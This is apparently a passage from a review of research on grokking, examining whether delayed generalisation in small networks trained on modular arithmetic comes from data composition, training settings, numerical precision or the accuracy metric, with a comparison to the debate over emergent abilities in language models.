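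Test accuracy stayed on a plateau when the training data contained no examples from the rare clusters, but rose late when it included a small share of them, with the total number of examples unchanged. The delay also appeared with 4,000 and 5,000 training examples when the rare clusters were sampled at 1% or 5% of the normal rate. In a second dataset, where clusters of the same class lay close together, networks generalised late even to clusters missing from training, presumably because they could learn from neighbouring clusters.

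The experiment shows that the composition of the training set matters as well as its size, but it does not separate the effect of distribution shift from that of scarce data. With 4,000 examples and one cluster per class sampled at 1%, each rare cluster has about ten examples and each common one about 990. The dataset is large, but it contains very few examples of the part that the network learns late. The paper is also inconsistent about what happens without a deliberate imbalance. The main text reports grokking only in quite small samples, while a figure caption describes it at every size, becoming more intense as the dataset shrinks.

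The late rise may also be a different pattern from the one in modular arithmetic. A network that had learned only the common clusters, and guessed among four classes on the rare ones, would score 62.5% on the balanced test. A rise from there to nearly 100% would mean that it had learned the rare clusters late. In the headline run of Power and colleagues, the network started near chance on all the equations it had not seen. Their training and held-out equations were also drawn at random from the same table, so the two sets differed only by sampling variation.

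Carvalho and colleagues say their method needs little tuning, but in all the reported experiments they multiplied every starting weight by eight, following earlier work on inducing grokking. A sceptic could therefore reasonably ask whether an under-sampled cluster would cause the same delay in a network with ordinary starting weights.

### Corrupting the answers

Including wrong answers in the training data helps to distinguish what a network has memorised from what it has learned as a general rule. If the data contain 3 + 5 = 41, a network that answers 41 must have memorised that entry, while one that answers 8 has applied the rule for addition instead.

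Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got close to 100% on the held-out sums. The same network could therefore memorise wrong answers and follow the rule for addition. Half of the held-out sums have a mirror in training (b + a for a + b), and 65% of those mirrors have the right answer, so a network that had learned only that order doesn't matter would score only about 33%.

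With strong weight decay, the network first fitted the corrupted data and generalised, then dropped the wrong answers. Held-out accuracy stayed at 100%, but training accuracy fell to about 65% because the network now gave the correct sums for the corrupted equations, while Doshi and colleagues still counted the wrong sums as correct. They also removed units one at a time from a network that had learned both the wrong answers and how to add. When they started with the units whose weights looked least like regular waves, the network lost the wrong answers but still did well on held-out sums. When they removed units in the opposite order, it kept the wrong answers but did badly on held-out sums.

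They then combined 17 training fractions with 19 levels of corruption between 0 and 90%. Networks with more data tolerated more corruption. With very high corruption or very little data, they memorised everything and did no better than guessing on the held-out sums. This agrees with Power and colleagues' own test with corrupted answers. But the map of these results includes only accuracy at the end of training, so it shows which combinations led to generalisation but not how late it happened.

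### What an induced delay can show

If researchers can produce a delay by adding junk inputs or thinning out a cluster, a critic may conclude that they are also producing it in ordinary experiments. An example from Miller and colleagues supports this suspicion. They got a late rise from linear regression with only two training points and four inputs, one of which was useful. To get a clear delay, they had to start the model with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the other three. The delay disappeared when all the starting weight was on the useful input. Without the penalty on large weights, the model showed no late rise in a million passes. They acknowledged that the example needed a very specific set-up, and the delay is clearly an artifact of that set-up.

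The same reasoning is harder to apply to the other experiments. Power and colleagues saw grokking on tables with no random bits, no corrupted answers and no deliberately under-sampled cluster. Each of these can lengthen or create a delay in some setting, but none is necessary for one. Scarce data remains the obvious candidate for the cause in the original experiments, since the delay there shrank as the training fraction grew.

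The graded results are also hard to explain by selective reporting. Someone choosing runs to produce the relation in Miller and colleagues' data would have had to pick progressively slower networks at each dose, for all six operations. If some property of the data governs the timing, we would expect a controlled change to have a dependable effect.

A graded response doesn't rule out every artifact. The score of a network that merely ignores order also rises smoothly with the training fraction. A dose-response relation is good evidence that the changed ingredient affects the measurement, but it doesn't show whether the measurement reflects learning of the rule, or whether the ingredient is ever that strong outside a designed dataset. Real data do contain useless inputs and rare subgroups, but an experiment with 40 random bits and a table of 49 entries can't show how strong these ingredients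 usually are.

### Controls with random labels

A negative control is a run in which the effect should not occur. For grokking, the natural control replaces every training answer with a random one and keeps everything else the same, including the network, settings, number of seeds and success criterion. Training accuracy should still reach 100%, since the network can memorise the random answers. Held-out accuracy should stay near chance for at least as many steps as the slowest successful run with true answers took. If it still rises late in training, the code, the split or the metric is faulty.

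The random-label control goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted the labels, and several aspects of training hardly changed, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network has found a rule. The grokking studies described here include only partial versions of this control.

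| Study | What the researchers randomised | Held-out result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Up to 3,000 training answers | Generalisation became harder with many wrong answers | Many answers stayed correct |
| Doshi and colleagues | Up to 90% of training answers | Chance level at very high corruption | Runs of about 2,000 steps, never fully random |

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also randomises a chosen share of the training answers, for arithmetic modulo 113. Power and colleagues' network memorised one polynomial but never generalised from it. They described this polynomial as "effectively random" to the model, which makes it a natural stand-in for a random table.

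*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) gave networks an extra training signal about which examples belong together. With the true groupings, 22 of 30 runs reached 95% test accuracy within 50,000 passes, and with shuffled groupings of the same sizes, none of 20 did, so the content of the signal mattered. But all ten runs with no extra signal also succeeded, which means the shuffled groupings blocked generalisation. A control with random answers, by contrast, removes the rule from the training data and tests whether accuracy rises without it.

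Researchers can randomise the split as well. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a lag between grammar examples whose key phrases appeared in the training text and examples whose phrases did not. To check whether the lag could be due to chance, it randomly reassigns the examples to groups of the same sizes 1,000 times and counts how often the resulting lag is at least as long as the original.

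A table that gives each *unordered* pair one random answer would test for leakage between mirrored pairs. In such a table, *x* and *y* give the same result in either order, but no other rule exists. A network trained on half of the table could reach about 50% on the rest by ignoring order, and further training should not raise that figure. Random training answers would not expose this leakage, because a mirrored entry with a random answer contains no information about its partner.

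## Experiments that sweep the training settings

Researchers can also change the delay by altering the training settings while keeping the data fixed. Power and colleagues found that their network generalised only when the learning rate lay within a range of one order of magnitude. Late generalisation would look like an artifact of the set-up if it appeared only at one carefully chosen combination of settings, and less like one if it appeared across a broad range of settings and its timing followed a rule across that range. To test this, researchers train networks over a grid of settings and record the outcome at each point.

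### A map with four outcomes

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) called such maps phase diagrams, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Most of its diagrams used a toy model of addition. The model gave each number an embedding, which is a trainable list of coordinates. It then added the two numbers' embeddings and passed the sum to a small network, the decoder, which produced the answer. The embeddings and the decoder had separate learning rates, and only the decoder had weight decay. In three of the diagrams, the decoder's learning rate ran from 0.00001 to 0.01 and its weight decay from 0 up to 10 or 20.

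The researchers classified each run by when it reached 90% accuracy.

| Outcome | 90% on training data within 100,000 steps | 90% on held-out data within 100,000 steps | Gap under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (immediate generalisation) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | |
| Confusion (failure to learn) | No | No | |

All three diagrams contained all four outcomes. Decoders that learned fast memorised the training data when weight decay was low and failed to fit it when weight decay was high. Grokking occurred in a band between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues explained this as a competition between the decoder and the embeddings. If the decoder learns much faster, it can memorise answers before the numbers' embeddings have moved from arbitrary positions into an arrangement that reflects addition. They wrote that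 grokking seemed to be "an undesirable phase that stems from improperly tuned hyperparameters".

A transformer trained on addition modulo 53 gave a comparable map. Adding some weight decay to the decoder made it generalise much sooner. With a high dropout rate, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

The maps show that adjusting ordinary settings can move a model from memorisation through grokking to immediate generalisation. They are less useful for measuring the size of the grokking region, because its borders depend on the cut-offs. Increasing the gap from 999 to 1,001 steps changes a run's label from comprehension to grokking, and a run that would have generalised at step 150,000 counts as memorisation. The toy addition task also had only 55 distinct sums, with 45 in training, so 90% held-out accuracy meant nine right answers out of ten. Counting 3 + 5 and 5 +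 3 as one sum did prevent leakage between mirrored pairs.

Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, rebuilt these experiments with their own code and reproduced the diagrams for the toy model. They first had to ask Liu and colleagues for details missing from the original paper, including the toy model's activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input). They also tried a wider range of settings on images of handwritten digits, and concluded that the region Liu and colleagues had labelled memorisation was grokking with an even longer delay.

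### A sweep on addition modulo 97

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (March 2026), Manir and Rupa trained networks on a fixed 20% of the addition table modulo 97. They defined the delay as the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy, and reported runs that never reached the held-out threshold.

The first comparison was between a one-layer transformer and a four-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention. The two used different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), and their settings were "matched" in the sense that each network trained under a configuration known to suit it. All ten runs grokked, with an average delay of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.11. In an earlier comparison, with a poorly configured transformer, the ratio had been 2.18. Most of that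 larger difference came from the settings, but a researcher who published only the earlier comparison would have attributed it to the architecture.

Manir and Rupa then tried six strengths of weight decay on the transformer, with three seeds each, and found the shortest average delay, 24,000 steps, at a strength of 5.0. When they ran five seeds at that strength, the average was 50,800 steps, the same average they had found at a strength of 1.0. A sweep can easily mislead in this way because the lowest of six noisy averages is likely to be partly luck. Manir and Rupa nevertheless called the resulting ratio between the architectures, 1.90, definitive. The transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, so five seeds are too few to establish the ratio that precisely.

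The results for depth also depend on the settings.

| MLP | Width | Learning rate | Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 layers | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | |
| 4 layers | 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 8 layers, residual | 512 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3 of 5 | 33,333 |

A residual network adds each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Manir and Rupa concluded that extra depth requires this kind of stabilisation. But the eight-layer network was also twice as wide as the failing four-layer one, and it used layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) and a cap on the size of each gradient, so the experiment doesn't show which change made it succeed. Four-layer networks also grokked in every run when they were wider and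 used less weight decay.

The failing four-layer networks never reached 99% training accuracy, which contradicts the suggestion in the paper's discussion of depth that they memorised the data and then became stuck. The paper's later discussion of activation functions gives a more plausible reason, that the decay was too strong for that network to memorise the data at all. At the same settings, but with the original activation function, GELU, replaced, two of five runs grokked with ReLU and three of five with tanh. In wider networks with lighter decay, all five GELU runs grokked, over four times as fast as with ReLU, but only two of the tanh runs did.

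The MLP grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.03, all three seeds grokked at strengths from 0.0001 to 0.001. At 0.002, none fit the training data within 60,000 steps. One seed in three grokked at 0.00005, and none did at 0.00001. The transformer grokked over a wider range. All its runs grokked at every strength tested from 0.1 to 5.0, a fifty-fold range in which the sweep found no upper limit, and none did at 0.01. Ootani, using a much smaller transformer, also saw success rise with moderate decay and collapse when the decay was too strong.

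### Why weight decay sets the pace

The simplest form of weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − *hw* at each step, where *h* is the learning rate and *w* is the decay strength. If nothing else changed the weight, *n* steps would leave a fraction (1 − *hw*)^*n* of it, which is close to e^(−*hwn*). After 1/(*hw*) steps, the weight would shrink to about 37% of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.001, this takes 1,000 steps at a decay strength of 1 and 10,000 at 0.1.

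Once a network fits its training examples, the gradient of the training loss becomes small, and weight decay is one of the main forces still changing the weights. If the memorised solution needs larger weights than the general one, weight decay gradually removes it. The delay before the network generalises should then be some multiple of 1/(*hw*).

Momentum carries part of each update into the next, so repeated small pushes in the same direction add up and the time scale shortens. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, proved that for linear models with momentum *m*, where the decay passes through the momentum term, the scale is about (1 − *m*)/(*hw*) when decay is weak. At the common momentum of 0.9, this is a tenth of 1/(*hw*). Kim also trained a network on modular addition and found that its delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − *m*)/(*hw*).

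The published sweeps allow a rough check. The MLP and the one-task transformer below are from Manir and Rupa. The two-task network is from *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), which trained networks on addition and multiplication together, with three seeds at each strength. The measured time is the delay after memorisation for the first two networks, and the step at which accuracy on addition first reached 90% for the third.

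| Network | Weight decay | Time scale (steps) | Measured time (steps) | Measured time ÷ time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.0001 | 33,333 | 220,000 | 6.6 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 6,667 | 45,333 | 6.8 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3,333 | 25,333 | 7.6 |
| Two-task network | 0.1 | 10,000 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| Two-task network | 0.2 | 5,000 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| Two-task network | 0.5 | 2,000 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| Two-task network | 1.0 | 1,000 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
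| One-task transformer | 0.1 | 10,000 | 202,667 | 20 |
| One-task transformer | 0.5 | 2,000 | 35,333 | 18 |
| One-task transformer | 1.0 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 44 |
| One-task transformer | 5.0 | 200 | 24,000 | 120 |

For the MLP, the delay is about seven time scales across a tenfold range of decay. The two-task network's delay also stays close to a constant multiple of the time scale until the strongest decay. The one-task transformer's delay does so only under weak decay. Beyond a strength of 0.5, its delay stops shrinking even though the time scale continues to, so something else must be limiting the speed. The multiple also depends on the network. At the same learning rate and decay, the MLP took 196,800 steps on average with ReLU and 45,600 with GELU.

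Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, tested the rule on a much finer grid. They trained 7,560 MLPs on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, across an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. Among the networks that grokked, the time to reach 10% held-out accuracy was inversely proportional to *hw*. A grid of 1,890 transformers showed the same scaling for the time to reach 80%. Selective reporting could hardly produce such a regular pattern, as was also true of Miller and colleagues' results with added bits.

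The rule also means that one edge of the grokking region depends on when the researcher stops training. If a network needs a fixed number of time scales to generalise, training it ten times longer lets it generalise with a tenth of the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues' border between memorisation and grokking had the shape this predicts. Where weight decay was weak, the learning rate along the border was inversely proportional to it.

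By the same reasoning, the failures at low decay in Manir and Rupa's sweep do not show that weak decay prevents grokking, because they are what one would expect if the runs stopped too early. At seven time scales, the MLP with a decay strength of 0.00005 would need about 467,000 steps, slightly more than its budget of 400,000, and one of the three seeds did succeed, with a delay of 388,000 steps. At 0.00001, it would need about 2.3 million steps. The upper edge is different because at a strength of 0.002 the MLP could not fit its training data. Pracher and colleagues' theory likewise predicts that beyond a certain strength a network will not generalise however long it trains.

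Kim's and Pracher's results do not show what a network has learned. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models whose features never change can produce the same scaling. Kim also says that his mechanism does not explain the abrupt rise in accuracy or grokking without weight decay.

### Slingshots in runs without weight decay

Without weight decay, *w* is zero and 1/(*hw*) is infinite. The network in Power and colleagues' headline run still generalised without weight decay, but the two-task networks never grokked without it. Some other process must sometimes push the weights away from the memorised solution.

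Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, looked for that process in the same task as the headline run, modular division, with similar settings and no weight decay. Their transformer fitted the training examples by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the last layer's weights repeatedly grew quickly until the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the growth stopped. The network's internal features barely moved during the growth but changed rapidly at the spike. Thilak and colleagues called each cycle a slingshot and found that held-out accuracy tended to jump when one occurred.

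They traced the slingshot cycles to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the kind most grokking studies use. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of its recent size, plus a small constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. Late in training, when gradients are tiny, this division can turn them into large weight updates. A larger ε makes those updates smaller. When they raised ε, slingshots became rarer and grokking came later. At the largest value, 0.00001, they saw no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 training steps. They also saw no slingshots with plain gradient descent.

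Changing ε affects every late update, so the experiment doesn't isolate the spikes as the cause. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues showed in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) that slingshots are not sufficient for grokking. They trained a transformer without weight decay on half of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked with an ordinary random split. When they kept mirrored pairs (a + b and b + a) on the same side of the split, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, although slingshots still occurred.

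Tian and colleagues called this "anti-grokking", but networks can still generalise late with this kind of split. Keeping mirrored pairs together cut the share of distinct sums represented in training from about 75% to 50%. When Tian and colleagues separated enough pairs to raise that share to 68%, grokking returned. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan kept the pairs together and got late generalisation with a share of only 55%, using their own tuned method. How much data a network needs therefore seems to depend partly on how it is trained.

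### When rounding stops the learning

In many attempts to produce grokking without weight decay, the model memorises the training data and never generalises. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding errors caused some of these failures.

Softmax turns a network's scores for the possible answers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The loss then depends on the probability given to the correct answer. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep reducing this loss by multiplying all its scores by a number above one, which raises the probability of each correct answer without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the scores.

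The scores eventually grow too large for the precision of the arithmetic. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it at exactly 1. When the correct score is about 16 higher than the others, rounding therefore removes the other scores' contributions from the total. The computed probability becomes exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so the correct answer no longer supplies a gradient. If this happens to enough training examples, learning stops. With 64-bit numbers, the gap has to reach about 36, so the failure comes later.

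Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation on networks that had begun to generalise without weight decay. Progress stopped when the rounding failure began, and it stopped sooner with 32-bit than with 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the correct answer's gradient to zero by hand halted generalisation in much the same way. They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, and called this version StableMax. When an MLP was trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 without weight decay, it stayed at chance with ordinary softmax but grokked with StableMax. The StableMax network's weights grew substantially during training, so a network can generalise late without its weights shrinking.

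In another experiment, the researchers removed the part of each update that points along the existing weights, which mainly scales up the scores. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. This is strong evidence that the growth in scores contributes to the delay. The input format also affects the delay. When the researchers gave an MLP each number as a random 14-bit code, instead of a separate input for each of the 113 numbers, training and held-out accuracy rose together.

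Rounding errors mostly hide grokking in these experiments, so they don't support the view that it is an artifact. Better arithmetic made late generalisation appear in runs that had previously only memorised. Slingshots may give that view some support, since Prieto and colleagues suspect that they come from a similar numerical problem and may keep the softmax from failing completely. The headline run's late recovery could therefore be partly due to a quirk of Adam and finite-precision arithmetic. If so, its timing would be a poor guide to other optimisers, though the network's answers would still be correct.

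Later work supports the idea that StableMax makes training less sensitive to number format. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 31 with three values of ε. With StableMax, average accuracy was between 95.6% and 97.4% for all three values of ε, whether the loss used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Those runs used strong weight decay, so they don't test grokking without it.

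### Is grokking only bad tuning?

The strongest argument that grokking is an artifact of the set-up starts from the phase diagrams. If grokking lies between memorisation and immediate generalisation, researchers can often remove it by adjusting the settings. Liu and colleagues did so with dropout, and Prieto and colleagues by changing the update rule. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that tuning can lengthen or eliminate the delay in ridge regression, a simple linear method, and described grokking as "a consequence of specific training conditions". On this view, grokking appears because researchers choose settings poor enough that the network memorises first, but with just enough weight decay or noise that it generalises later.

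Some researchers also choose settings because they produce grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) fixed weight decay at 1.0 throughout, on the grounds that grokking would not otherwise occur within a practical training budget. This is a reasonable way to study what happens during grokking, but even many such studies cannot show how often people would come across it by accident. PyTorch, a widely used software library, sets weight decay to 0.01 by default in AdamW, the optimiser in many of these experiments. At that value, Manir and Rupa's transformer memorised the addition table but did not generalise in 400,000 steps.

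One critic reported in 2023 that training on modular arithmetic could avoid grokking altogether with no weight decay, a low learning rate, all the training examples in every step and 64-bit numbers for the loss. These settings were meant to remove every influence that might push the network towards a general solution, including the noise from small batches and the numerical errors that cause slingshots. Jeffares and van der Schaar later took up this critic's doubts about such simplified experiments.

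In the discussion under the post, the critic confirmed that the recipe had removed the generalisation rather than the delay. The network memorised and had not generalised when training ended at 30,000 steps. With batches of 50 examples, or a learning rate of 0.07, it did generalise within that time. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that a network may need some extra push after memorising, but it doesn't show that better tuning makes the network generalise at once. It also ended too early to show that the network would never generalise, since the headline run took far longer.

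Sweeps at different dataset sizes give a stronger reason to doubt that tuning alone determines whether grokking appears. Tian and colleagues trained transformers to compute *x*^*y* modulo 997, changing how many values *x* and *y* could take and sweeping the same grid of learning rates and weight decays each time. Grokking appeared at some settings with 197, 397 and 597 values, but at none with 97 or 797. On a harder version, modulo 1997, it did not appear at any of the seven sizes they tried. As the dataset grew, memorisation disappeared from the grid and immediate generalisation became more common.

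Tian and colleagues concluded that no choice of settings can produce grokking once the training data are ample. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because they varied only two settings and used a single starting point and seed for each dataset. Other researchers have produced delayed generalization on images and text by enlarging the starting weights, which Tian and colleagues did not vary. Still, if the same sweep finds grokking at some dataset sizes and not at others, the sweep alone cannot create it.

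With scarce data, ordinary tuning may shorten the delay without removing it. Liu and colleagues' toy addition model, which could generalise immediately, trained on 45 of 55 sums, or 82% of the table. Manir and Rupa used 20%. They looked for the decay strength that gave the shortest delay, but even the shortest average was 24,000 steps. Power and colleagues tuned for good performance on two of their tasks and still found late generalisation when the dataset was close to the smallest that worked. Bad tuning is therefore a better explanation for the delay in Liu and colleagues' model than in the other two studies.

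How grokking depends on the training settings can be a useful finding in itself, just as a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which water boils is a finding about water. The sweeps provide a similar chart for grokking, along with a rule that predicts how its timing changes with the learning rate or weight decay. But they give no reason to expect grokking in ordinary training, where people usually have more data relative to the task, make far fewer passes through the data and stop when held-out performance stalls.

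## Changing the metric and the axis

Even if researchers repeated every sweep of the training settings, accuracy or the axis they plot it on could still misrepresent how the networks changed. They can check for such a measurement artifact by measuring or plotting the same training run differently.

A typical grokking curve supports the claims that generalisation is late and that it is sudden. It is late because held-out accuracy rises long after training accuracy, and sudden because held-out accuracy rises quickly once it starts. A curve can show either feature without the other. Jeffares and van der Schaar list both among the features that make a curve seem more "grokking-like", along with near-perfect training accuracy.

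### The logarithmic axis

A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width. If it runs from one step to a million, the first 1,000 steps fill half the width and the last 900,000 fill a sixth. In the headline run of Power and colleagues, most of the rise in held-out accuracy came in those last 900,000 steps. The rise took about 90% of the training, but it looks like an abrupt jump near the right-hand edge of the figure.

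The critic who suppressed late generalisation with 64-bit arithmetic made this point in the same 2023 post. He estimated that the climb takes up roughly 80 to 95% of all training steps, depending on how its start and end are defined. Another researcher objected to logarithmic axes in a discussion of a different grokking paper, and replotted five seeds of addition modulo 113 on a linear axis. He said the usual plots make grokking look far more sudden than it is, and the change in the size of the weights look smoother.

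The objection applies to how suddenly the network generalizes, not to how late, because changing the axis cannot change the order of events. At step 100,000, the network in the headline run was still close to guessing on the held-out data, about 99,000 steps after it had fitted its training data. On a linear axis, though, this flat stretch would fill only a tenth of the width, and the curve would show a short wait followed by a very slow climb.

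Some rises are quick on a linear axis too. The critic accepted this, and said it happens mostly with explicit weight decay, which the headline run did not use. In Lin and Wang's parity runs, for example, the middle of the rise took at most a fifth as long as the flat stretch before it, though they had selected the runs for that shape.

### How a smoothly falling loss can produce a late jump

Accuracy can also mislead, whatever the axis. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) shows this with a model simple enough to solve on paper. A "teacher" multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results. The inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. A "student" of the same form starts with different random weights and learns from *N* examples of the teacher's answers by reducing its average squared error.

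The held-out loss, which is the average squared error on new examples, equals the sum of the squared differences between the student's weights and the teacher's. The training loss depends on the same differences, but a finite sample of inputs varies more in some directions than in others. In directions where the training inputs hardly vary, an error in the weights adds little to the training loss, so training corrects it slowly. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the same error adds as much to the held-out loss as any other error of its size. If there are more training examples than weights, both losses fall towards zero, but the held-out loss falls more slowly.

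A task with numerical answers has no natural division into right and wrong, so Levi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a threshold, ε. The errors follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss, *L*, which gives

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2*L*)).

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. Accuracy is about 8% when the loss is 100 times the threshold, 25% when it is ten times the threshold, 68% when the two are equal and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the threshold.

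The table applies their formulas to one of the cases they plotted, with 0.9 weights per training example, a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001. The held-out loss starts at about 1.

| Step | Training loss | Held-out loss | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.00017 | 0.017 | 98% | 19% |
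| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.000085 | 100% | 99.9% |

Training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps and held-out accuracy after about 22,900, a delay of about 20,500 steps. But the held-out loss falls from the start, and nothing special happens to the student when its held-out accuracy climbs. With a threshold of 0.1, the delay in the same run would be only about 2,000 steps.

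For very small thresholds, Levi and colleagues derived a formula for the delay. If λ is the number of weights per training example (*d*/*N*) and η is the learning rate, then

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

With a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 700 steps when λ is 0.5 and 56,000 when it is 0.9. Scarcer data therefore lengthen the delay, as in Power and colleagues' experiments, but the student never has a separate memorising stage. Levi and colleagues concluded that grokking in this model is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", not a change from memorisation to understanding.

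*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports a similar case, in which the same training run on a student-teacher task appeared to grok or not depending on the accuracy threshold. The training and test losses stayed close throughout. The paper recommends studying loss, since a delay in loss is stronger evidence than a delay in accuracy.

These examples show that accuracy can jump late without the network suddenly learning a rule, but not that every grokking curve has this cause. When the linear student has more examples than weights, only the teacher's weights fit all the training data exactly, so the student cannot memorise the answers without learning the rule. Power and colleagues' transformer could memorise answers without learning a rule, since it also fitted thousands of answers that followed none.

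Levi and colleagues wrote that their mechanism was not a general theory of grokking. Their model without weight decay cannot produce a held-out loss that rises before it falls, or the special weight structures that other researchers have found in networks trained on arithmetic. They also tried a two-layer network on addition modulo 48, and found some indication that the delay grew with scarcer data in the way the linear model suggests. But the linear model's delay becomes infinite at λ = 1, while these networks stopped generalising at about 0.083, so they had to shift the curve to fit the results, which makes the similar shape weak evidence of a shared cause.

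### The parallel dispute about language models

A better-known version of this argument concerns "emergent abilities", which large language models have and smaller ones appear to lack. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these abilities appear suddenly only because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its errors on the digits are independent. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets 3% of the sums right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a late jump on whole sums. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.2% will probably score zero on 100 questions.

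"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models on addition and multiplication. When the paper counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used those metrics.

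They also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the larger networks. Levi and colleagues used the same kind of threshold.

Later evidence is mixed. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models and found that scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose sharply. It suggests that errors accumulating over several reasoning steps may explain the pattern. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that persisted when the metric changed. They followed models through training and plotted exam scores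 against training loss. On four-option questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The average probability the models gave the correct option began to rise at about the same loss.

Du and colleagues also showed how a continuous metric can mislead. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, improved even before the loss reached 2.2. But it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average, so it can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

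Other replies concern what a jump means. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height improves gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many useful tasks are similar because every step must be right, and often nobody knows in advance how to break them into steps that improve predictably. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not enable a model with fewer layers to solve it.

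Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models can show emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases. It cites sharp changes within single training runs in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures change abruptly at the same time.

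Schaeffer and colleagues' main comparisons put separate models of different sizes on one curve, so studies of single runs are closer to grokking. Their five-digit argument also does not apply to Power and colleagues' tasks, where each answer is a single symbol. Accuracy on those tasks is still all-or-nothing, because the network is marked correct only if it gives the right symbol the highest score.

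### Held-out loss on the original task

In the headline run, the held-out loss rose until about step 100,000 before falling again, so the late accuracy did not come only from applying a threshold to a steadily falling loss. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) found the same sequence on similar tasks, where the loss fell at first, then rose, then fell rapidly to zero when the network grokked. The delay therefore appears in a continuous metric too, and Levi and colleagues' explanation does not fit these runs.

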